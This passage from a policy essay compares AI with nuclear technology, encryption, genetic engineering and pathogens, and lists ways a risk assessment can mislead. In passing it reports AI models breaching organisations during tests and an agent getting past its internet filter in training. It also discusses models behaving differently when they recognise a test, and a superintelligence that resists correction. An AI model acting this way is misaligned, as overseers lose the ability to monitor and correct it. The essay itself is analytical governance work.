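Vermeer's report for the research organisation RAND, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), comes closest to a comparison by properties. Vermeer asks whether a technology poses security or safety risks, whether it has both military and civilian uses, whether it is hard for newcomers to develop, and whether it involves physical assets that governments can control. Nuclear technology meets all four conditions. Encryption is risky and has both kinds of use, but newcomers can develop it easily and it involves no physical assets to control. The internet posed no obvious safety risk when it began, whereas genetic engineering did. Newcomers could enter genetic engineering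 fairly easily, but the work involved cell cultures and human subjects that regulators could oversee.

Vermeer then matches kinds of AI to these precedents. An international body like the one for nuclear energy might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on controllable hardware. The internet's model, in which private groups set most of the standards, might suit AI with minimal risks. For AI that is dangerous but easy to develop, Vermeer recommends governance like that of genetic engineering and warns against copying the governance of encryption.

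Encryption is the best precedent for a published model. The American government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad with export controls, but people went on sharing the algorithms and software, and free-speech law made the controls doubtful. This is good evidence that governments struggle to control something people can copy, but weaker evidence that they shouldn't try, because one more person with encryption can usually do only limited harm. Vermeer notes that the spread of encryption probably posed smaller security risks than those people now consider for AI.

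Voluntary restraint in genetic engineering has both succeeded and failed. In the 1970s, scientists worried that bacteria carrying recombined DNA might cause cancer, so they voluntarily paused some experiments, and researchers everywhere complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on safety rules for resuming the work. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared, scientists again called for restraint, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited. Vermeer attributes the earlier success partly to a small community and a narrow technical question, whereas editing embryos involved more people, more money and harder ethical disagreements.

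On that account, a pause is more likely to work among the few companies that run frontier training programmes than among everyone who can modify a published model. Vermeer thought a moratorium on AI was unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks, and noted that developers had promptly ignored a call for one in 2023. He allowed that a serious incident might change this. The pauses of 2026 did follow incidents, but each company paused only its own work, a much weaker step than what the biologists did.

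Vermeer's criteria leave out growth and detectability, so they can't distinguish a published model from an agent copying itself, since both are cheap to run and hard to control physically. A model can also change category in a day. It may resemble nuclear technology while a company keeps it private, but it becomes much more like encryption when the company publishes the file.

### AI as a technology that spreads slowly

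Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to compare AI with electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

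Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. Even in ordinary work, many people can use AI without using it much. They cite a study that found 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

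Later figures fit this view fairly well. "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future" (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, the share would double in about 28 months, seven times as long as time horizons take to double. Both growth rates can be right, because time horizons measure what the best system can do, not how many firms use AI.

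But none of the three AI columns depends on how quickly firms reorganise. A fraudster can use AI without redesigning a factory or persuading a hospital board. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares.

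The original essay also claims that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. If so, the growth of capability inside a laboratory would matter much less. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against this, since Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests and OpenAI's agent got past its internet filter during training. They show that harm can reach outsiders before a company releases anything, though a few incidents can't establish where most of the risk lies.

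The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the argument's claims. The first two, that AI spreads slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits, belong in the growth row. The paper also rejects the claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without first giving them the right goals, which concerns controllability. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. This objection is sound, since exponential growth also starts slowly, but it doesn't show that AI's effects will later speed up.

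In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controlling material won't work for AI as it did for nuclear weapons. They see no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main example is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed people for years and anyone can download it, yet defenders have used it to make computer systems safer.

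Sastry, Heim and colleagues favour controlling AI through chips, while Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience. Much of their apparent disagreement disappears once the hazards are considered separately, because chips are a real bottleneck for training a frontier model but hardly an obstacle to using a downloaded one. Resilience is therefore a strong answer to misuse of published models, though Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the transition won't be smooth. It is a much weaker answer to any failure that nobody could recover from.

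### The nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development and that experts disagree about its risks. Amar Bhidé, a business scholar, made a related objection in *The Boring Truth About AI* (2023). He expected AI to develop gradually, with people adapting along the way, and its practical usefulness to remain uncertain.

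Of these objections, Bhidé's belongs in the table's growth row, and the difficulty of detecting software belongs under detectability. The table has no row for private ownership or disagreement about risk, although both affect what a government can do. It can therefore suggest that controlling chips is physically possible, but it can't show that rival governments would agree to it.

Hatz's main answer to the critics is that a comparison can be useful without a close match. People can use it to find concepts, learn from failed policies, or make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In 1946, for example, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some researchers conclude that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in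 one country's lead. That conclusion depends on how governments behave, so it could hold even if chips and uranium had nothing in common.

Hatz describes an earlier paper in which Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that important AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. A developer therefore shouldn't postpone safety research in the hope of a long lead later.

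A comparison that borrows a mechanism from another technology needs a much closer match between the two technologies. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Countries would refrain from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI because their rivals could sabotage the infrastructure they needed. Sabotage works only if the rival finds the training project before it finishes, whereas a country with missiles on hidden submarines can deter an attack without detecting it in advance, because it can retaliate afterwards. Finding the project may be possible if the site draws 42 megawatts. If better software cuts the power to 420 kilowatts, the rival may never find it. Sabotage would also do nothing about a model that is already public.

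*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, and to earlier waves of computing in how it spreads. The nuclear comparison is based on consequences that could be catastrophic and irreversible, not on physics. Makrehchi identifies the speed of spread as the key difference and doubts that slow treaties can keep up.

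This makes severity the decisive property. Severity is a reasonable basis for deciding how much effort to devote, but it gives little help in choosing a precaution, because two equally large catastrophes can need completely different ones. Makrehchi also proposes more specific tests, including whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight and whether harm grows faster than oversight can. Another test treats AI as bounded while computing power, energy and data remain scarce. Such bounds alone shouldn't reassure anyone, since the limits on training by 2030 are about 2,000 times higher than the example run in step two.

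Makrehchi also argues that past upheavals were never complete breaks, because new institutions eventually absorbed them. One of the examples is the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people. If that counts as absorption, a hazard can be well worth preventing even if institutions would eventually absorb it.

### The pathogen comparison

*Against Most AI Risk Analogies* quotes Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, likening AI to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain once it gets out. The comparison fits an agent that copies itself and keeps finding new servers. It fits a published model less well, because the file spreads only if people choose to copy it. It doesn't yet apply to a model that has stayed on its developer's servers, because that model hasn't got out.

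In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim argues that the differences between AI and pathogens outweigh the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences. AI could do harm through computer systems, markets, courts, governments and bodies, few of which evolved or were designed to withstand such attacks. Health services also know many ways to limit an epidemic, and laboratories have established safety standards, but Manheim found almost nothing comparable for AI.

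The point about targets is the strongest, because it concerns the hazard itself. It also affects the resource row, since nobody can list every system that a capable AI might exploit, whereas an assessor can count the people in a city who lack immunity. The points about mitigation and standards concern how well people have prepared, which can change while the hazard stays the same. For example, Manheim wrote that there was no body to receive reports of AI incidents, but California has required large developers to report critical ones since January 2026.

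One reader pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim replied that those hosts, too, are fairly fixed targets with evolved defences. Another reader doubted that immunology is well understood, since an immunologist asked whether a new vaccine would trigger an autoimmune reaction would probably recommend laboratory tests and trials. Manheim conceded the uncertainty but thought it supported his case. He argued that immunologists have expensive but reliable ways to find out, whereas AI developers can't verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and even then they learn little about later misuse.

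A commenter named Steve raised a more basic objection, that it is meaningless to ask whether the similarities between two things outweigh the differences. He and Manheim, he argued, are very similar if the subject is the human heart and probably quite different if the subject is films. A difference can undermine a particular point, but not comparison in general. Manheim answered that careful readers may separate the similarities from the differences, but many people don't, and their loose comparisons mislead the public.

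Both are largely right, and the examples Manheim accepts show that they differ little. He accepts that AI progress is exponential and that COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early. He also accepts that AI can proliferate like nuclear weapons. He strongly opposes saying that AI poses uncontrollable risks like pathogens do, or that regulators should treat it as they treat pathogens. The statements he accepts each name a property, while the ones he opposes encourage people to assume that AI shares all the properties of pathogens.

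A reader commenting on *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* suggested that computer security has more in common with biosecurity than AI risk does, particularly for DNA screening. Manheim agreed that computer security and biosecurity are very similar where a biological risk depends on protecting information. A stolen model file would raise much the same problem, whatever the model can do.

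### Reactors, space probes and computer security

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare building a safe superintelligence with three difficult kinds of engineering. Space probes are hard because engineers can't reach them after launch. Nuclear reactors are hard because the reaction can amplify itself quickly once it leaves a narrow safe range. Computer security is hard because attackers search for the rare conditions that a designer overlooked.

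The comparison with probes is about controllability. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units where another expected metric ones. The mistake would have been easy to fix on the ground. But even a distant probe can sometimes be repaired if it still accepts commands. In 2024, engineers restored readable data from Voyager 1 by moving some of its code away from a faulty memory chip, although each command took more than 22 hours to arrive.

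A company can likewise correct a model on its own servers, often within hours, so today's private models aren't much like lost probes. Published models are, because their developers can't change copies that other people hold. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, are comparing probes to a superintelligence that would resist correction even on the company's own machines. Someone who doesn't expect such a system will find the comparison unconvincing, and studying probes won't settle whether to expect one.

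The reactor comparison is about how fast a process grows relative to how fast people can respond. At Chernobyl in 1986, the control rods needed about 18 seconds to enter the core fully, and their graphite tips at first strengthened the reaction. The power surge destroyed the reactor before the rods were fully inserted. A frontier training programme is currently far from this situation, because time horizons double every four months and a company can pause in days. The comparison would become much closer if AI systems took over the research and each improvement made the next one come sooner. Its strength therefore depends on whether r is above 1, which is the unsettled question in step one.

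None of the five rows covers an opponent who adapts, which computer security has to deal with and fire safety does not. Yudkowsky raised this problem for nanomachines in 2000, when he objected that Freitas had tested his defences against a passive target. It arises today when someone misuses a published model, because they can try one attack after another until something works. It also arises with an AI agent, but only if the agent is trying to defeat the people controlling it, and we can't tell whether it is from its doubling time or the number of servers it needs.

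## How such an assessment goes wrong, and how to check one

An assessment by properties can mislead people even if its arithmetic is right. Most of the faults that cause this leave signs in the published text, so a reader can often find them without redoing the work.

### A false assumption inside a careful range

The designers of Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test from step two, knew they couldn't predict its yield exactly. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, their best guess was 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, almost double the top of that range. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6, so the designers were wrong by a factor of between two and three.

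Lithium-6 made up about 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel, and the designers counted on it to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They assumed the other 60 per cent, lithium-7, would do nothing. But fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, which released more tritium. The range of 4 to 8 megatons presumably allowed for uncertainty about how well the lithium-6 would burn, but it couldn't account for a reaction the designers had left out.

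A reader should therefore look for anything an assessment treats as zero, often with a word such as "inert", "negligible" or "fixed", and ask whether anyone has measured it. If nobody has, the reader can try a modest value and see whether the conclusion still holds. For example, people can train a published AI model further or connect it to better tools, so an assessment would be wrong to call the model's ability fixed. Nielsen (2026) reports in *Which Future?* that a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt made an open model far more helpful for dangerous biological work with a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training.

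When growth is exponential, an error in a limit changes the timing only slightly (step two), but an error in the growth rate compounds. If an assessor expects a hazard to double every ten months but it doubles every four, it will have grown 32-fold after 20 months instead of the expected fourfold.

Such predictions can succeed, despite Castle Bravo. Nielsen compares it with the 1946 calculation from step one, in which physicists correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They didn't need an exact number, whereas Bravo's yield depended directly on the reaction its designers had ignored. It makes sense to trust a conclusion with a wide margin more than a best guess, though two cases prove little.

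### The technology and its setting

Bravo went wrong in a second way when the wind changed and carried the fallout over inhabited atolls instead of the open ocean (Wellerstein 2014, *Castle Bravo at 60*). About 665 island residents received too much radiation, according to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013). The same bomb in a different wind would have harmed far fewer people, so that number depended on the weather and where people lived as well as on the bomb.

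The Americans already knew that fallout could travel far downwind, because they had mapped it after the first nuclear test in New Mexico in 1945 and after many tests in Nevada from 1951. But Wellerstein explains that before the Bravo test, they generally mapped only the upwind fallout from their tests in the Marshall Islands. When they tested the 10.4-megaton Ivy Mike device in 1952, most of the fallout went north with the wind, but they mapped only the small part that went south. Anyone who relied on that map would have concluded that the fallout had a short reach, because the map left out the area downwind.

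*Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) divides the factors that decide whether people can control an outbreak into those of the pathogen, the population and the available interventions, and accepts that these overlap. An illness's severity, for instance, depends largely on the pathogen, but it also affects how willing people are to follow health advice. An outbreak that starts in a city can be harder to control because diseases tend to spread faster there, or easier because doctors may diagnose them sooner.

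Thompson and colleagues also point out that an outbreak may be controllable in a rich country but not in a poor one. With an R0 of 3, for instance, a health service has to isolate more than two-thirds of infected people to end the outbreak, even if it isolates them instantly (step four). A service that reaches 80 per cent can therefore end an outbreak that one reaching 60 per cent can't. An assessor who studied the rich country and entered "controllable" in the virus's profile would be wrong about the poor one.

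The word "controllable" needs a definition too. Thompson and colleagues give three examples for infectious disease: ending transmission within an area, keeping new infections below one per case, and keeping the number of severe cases below a set level. The British government chose the second for mpox in 2022–2023 because it thought elimination was impossible then. Someone who calls AI controllable may mean that a company can stop its own training run, that governments can stop every large run, or that the damage will stay tolerable. Evidence that a company can stop its own run is very weak evidence for the other two claims.

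A reader can find this fault by imagining the same technology in another country or company and asking which entries would change. Those entries should be labelled with the setting they came from. For example, OpenAI's pause within five days shows how quickly OpenAI could act in September 2026, but a developer with fewer staff might not be able to pause as fast.

It is unreasonable to expect an assessor to separate the technology completely from its setting, since even R0 depends on how often people meet. Thompson and colleagues argue that simple models with clear assumptions are often better than one model that includes every factor, particularly when officials have to decide quickly. Ideally, they would use several models together.

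### Scores that reverse the ranking

Organisations often rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid that plots how likely each hazard is against how much harm it would do. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* notes that people recommend matrices especially when they have little or no data. Matrices are flawed because they replace numbers with a few broad categories.

Suppose an organisation scores a chance below one-third as 1, a chance from one-third to two-thirds as 2, and anything higher as 3. It scores fewer than 100 deaths as 1, 100 to 200 as 2, and more than 200 as 3. It then compares two invented hazards:

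| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 35 per cent (score 2) | 32 per cent (score 1) |
| Deaths if it happens | 110 (score 2) | 290 (score 3) |
| Scores multiplied | 4 | 3 |
| Scores added | 4 | 4 |
| Expected deaths | 38.5 | 92.8 |

Multiplying the scores ranks A first and adding them gives a tie, although B has more than twice the expected deaths. The matrix puts chances of 32 and 35 per cent a full category apart, and it barely lowers A's score for being near the bottom of both its categories.

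In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that such matrices can do worse than chance. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), this can happen when likelihood and harm are negatively correlated, so that the more likely hazards do less damage, and this pattern is quite common. If every pair of hazards looked like A and B, the matrix would rank every pair wrongly, while random guessing would rank about half of them correctly.

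Colours can make the problem worse. A review in JPT, a petroleum-industry journal, found that most of the papers it examined contained inconsistently coloured risk matrices. Some red cells, which mark unacceptable risks, represented less risk than some yellow ones.

Better design helps a little. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a version in which the cells get larger as the risk increases, and the British government used this design in its 2020 National Risk Register. People who used it to compare risks answered 11 out of 18 questions correctly. If each question had two possible answers, guessing would get about nine right, so this result gives little support for using matrices in close decisions. A matrix may still be good enough to separate a trivial hazard from an enormous one.

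Using real numbers instead of scores doesn't solve every problem. American agencies have used a formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence to decide which sites to protect from terrorists. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) questions whether this formula directs money to the right places, partly because the factors can be correlated.

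Multiplying the average chance of an attack by the average chance that it succeeds can rank the safer of two sites as the more dangerous. Suppose an attack would do equal damage at either site. Guards protect the first site on half of all nights. On those nights nobody attacks, though an attack would have a 20 per cent chance of success. On the other nights, the chance of an attack is 2 per cent and its chance of success is 80 per cent. The averages are 1 per cent and 50 per cent, which multiply to 0.5 per cent. The real chance of a successful attack is 0.8 per cent a night, because attackers come when the guards are away. At the second site, the chance of an attack is always 1 per cent and its chance of success is always 60 per cent. This gives a real chance of 0.6 per cent, which is lower than the first site's real chance but higher than the 0.5 per cent calculated from its averages.

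The properties in an AI profile can be correlated in much the same way. A more capable model may be better at both causing harm and recognising a safety test. An assessor who multiplies the average chance of harm by the average chance of missing it could therefore underestimate the danger.

Multiplying risk factors also means that a single zero makes the whole score zero. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against assessing every kind of danger by multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access. A chatbot that never acts on its own would score zero for autonomy, and so zero for risk, even if a criminal could use its answers to do great harm.

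If an assessment ranks hazards by a combined score, a reader should recalculate the ranking from the original values. If the assessment doesn't give those values, the ranking deserves little trust.

### Values that change after the assessment

Pathogens evolve, so a virus that a few simple measures can control at first may require many more once it has adapted to people. Thompson and colleagues cite the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus, which caused a surge of cases in Britain and led to strict new measures.

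Values can also change because a safeguard is working, and this is easy to misread. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average, 0.8 of them before symptoms and 1.2 afterwards. The share of transmission without symptoms, θ, is then 40 per cent. If people start staying at home when they feel ill, and this cuts the later infections to 0.2, each case infects only one other person, but θ rises to 80 per cent. In step three, a high θ meant that isolating sick people would do little, but here θ has risen because isolation is working. Thompson and colleagues warn about this reversal.

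Other measurements are out of date by the time they are made. If patients reach hospital ten days after infection and infections double every three days, there are about ten times as many new infections when those patients arrive as when they were infected. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for hospital care kept rising for some time after effective measures began.

If AI time horizons double every four months, a figure from October 2025 was about eight times too low by October 2026. A paper that spent that year in peer review would have been badly out of date when it was published, even if it contained no mistakes. Signs of this problem are a value without a date, or a single date for an assessment whose data come from several years.

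Some parts of an assessment go out of date faster than others. The rule that perfect isolation works only when θ is below 1/R0 is as valid as it was in 2004, although its inputs change. The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb of a given design hasn't changed either. An assessor can save effort by updating often only the values that change quickly.

### Hazards that respond to the assessor

A fire doesn't spread differently because somebody has written a report about it, but an attacker may read the report and choose another target.

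Suppose a security service has one team of guards for two buildings. An attack on an unguarded building succeeds half the time. A full team reduces this to 10 per cent, and half a team to 30 per cent. From past attempts, the service estimates an 80 per cent chance that the next attack will be on the first building. If that estimate stays correct, sending the whole team there leaves an 18 per cent chance of a successful attack, while splitting the team leaves a 30 per cent chance. But if the attacker sees that all the guards are at the first building, they will attack the second and succeed half the time, so splitting the team would be better.

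In a passage quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox and colleagues suggest that the defender first predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, and then choose a defence with those responses in mind. In the example, this method finds the split.

Some defenders of the older methods reply that small invented examples don't show what happens in large, real assessments. A single counterexample disproves the claim that a formula always ranks risks correctly, but it doesn't show how often the formula fails. The newer method assumes that attackers know about the defences and choose well, which real attackers often don't, so its results are better treated as a cautious estimate than as a forecast.

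Pathogens are an intermediate case. They can't plan, but a treatment kills the strains it works on and leaves the others to spread, so its effectiveness may fall. People respond as well. If officials announce that an outbreak is under control, some people may stop taking precautions, which could make the announcement false.

An AI agent might respond more like an attacker. For example, a model with the evaluation awareness described in step three can behave differently when it recognises a test. Sienicki and Sienicki call the wider ability strategic competence, meaning how well a system anticipates what others will do and changes its plans. Evidence that AI systems would use this ability against the people controlling them is limited. Sienicki and Sienicki cite work showing that the best strategy in some mathematical models involves gaining power or keeping options open, but caution that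 trained systems may not follow such strategies.

A reader can check whether an assessment wrongly assumes that the hazard is passive by asking what would happen after publication. The assessment probably makes this mistake if it gives the same chance of attack before and after a safeguard, or if it lists the exact tests a model must pass without addressing whether the model could recognise them.

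### Effects on other hazards

AI can also be dangerous by changing the profile of another technology. The profile of an engineered pathogen, for instance, should include the laboratory skill needed to make it. If AI could replace some of that skill, more people could make the pathogen, although it would spread as before. An assessor who studied AI and pathogens separately might miss this danger.

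A randomised trial published in February 2026 measured one effect of this kind. In the trial, 153 novices carried out biology laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and the rest without. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core task (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, because about 19 out of 20 failed with or without them. It is also more informative than a written test, since a person can know every step of a procedure and still be unable to carry it out.

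However, the trial can't show that AI made no difference. There were only nine successes, so the 95 per cent interval for AI's effect runs from a fall of nearly four-fifths in the success rate to almost a threefold rise. A trial would need about 640 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The result also doesn't apply to people with laboratory training, who may gain more or less from AI than beginners, or to the models of late 2026, which are much more capable, at least at software tasks. An assessor should record it as a result for novices using mid-2025 models and leave the entry for current models open.

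Nielsen expects a much wider effect. He argues that if AI greatly speeds up science, it will speed up the discovery of new threats as well as new benefits, while many defences will still depend on slow institutions. He offers his graphs for this argument as aids to intuition, not rigorous models. AI could also speed up some defences, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. An assessor should consider effects on both threats and defences and name the entries that AI would change, because no one can check a claim like "AI makes everything more dangerous".

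### Benefits and the chance of recovery

The five properties leave out a technology's benefits. Nielsen argues that any sufficiently deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics helped lead to semiconductors as well as nuclear weapons, and biologists modify viruses to deliver gene therapy. Fire is dangerous too, but people would hardly give it up. They pay for fire safety instead, and Nielsen puts American spending on it at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014.

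It makes sense to leave benefits out of the profile. A technology's usefulness does not slow the growth of its hazards, and a single figure for benefits minus harms could let an enthusiastic developer hide a severe danger behind a large promised benefit. But anyone deciding whether to ban or restrict a technology also needs to know the benefits, who gets them and who bears the risk. Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, fell on the Marshall Islanders, who had little to gain from the test.

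Sienicki and Sienicki suggest several other variables for AI, including strategic competence, autonomy (how far a system acts without human approval), access (what it can affect), and persistence (how long its activity continues). They also consider weak safeguards, badly run organisations, competitive pressure, and whether people could recover from a catastrophe.

Access is probably the most useful of these for assessing a particular AI system, because it can make the same model nearly harmless or very dangerous. A model that can only read a hospital's database can't alter prescriptions directly, although a doctor might still follow its bad advice. Assessors can check access by listing a system's permissions and tools. Competitive pressure is also plausible, and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to weaken its pledge to pause is some evidence for it. But competitive pressure is much harder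 to measure than access.

Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that they don't supply a tested scale for any of their variables. Their formulas show which factors might matter, but not how much each contributes. The variables are therefore useful as a list of things to investigate, but a score calculated from them is not a probability.

The five properties also leave out recovery, which is a more substantial omission. Two disasters could kill the same number of people but lead to very different futures if survivors could rebuild after only one of them. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that its survivors avoid a permanent loss, and add a term for permanent losses that happen gradually, without a catastrophe.

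The chance of recovery after a catastrophe can mislead if someone reads it alone. Suppose the chance of a recoverable catastrophe is 9 per cent and the chance of a permanent one is 1 per cent, so the chance of recovery after a catastrophe is 90 per cent. If a new safeguard cuts the first figure to 1 per cent and the second to half a per cent, the chance of recovery falls to 67 per cent, even though both kinds of catastrophe have become less likely. A reader therefore also needs the total chance of a permanent loss.

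### Ten questions for a published assessment

1. What exactly is growing, and in what unit?
2. Which values did somebody measure, which come from a model, and which are guesses? A value borrowed by analogy from another technology is a guess until someone measures it.
3. What does the assessment leave out or hold constant, and would its conclusion change if that were wrong?
4. Did anyone look for the harm where it was most likely to appear? An empty map may only mean that nobody put a detector there.
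5. Which values would differ in another country, company or year?
6. What would count as having the hazard under control, and who would have to act?
7. Does the ranking stay the same when the reader uses the original numbers instead of scores, and allows for factors that rise and fall together?
8. Who might behave differently after reading the assessment, and could the hazard itself adapt?
9. Is the outcome it calculates the one people want to prevent? Freitas timed the conversion of the whole biosphere, although, as McCluskey objected, his machines could kill living things without converting them.
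10. Could the technology make another hazard worse or easier to stop, could people recover from the harm, and who would lose the benefits if a government restricted it?
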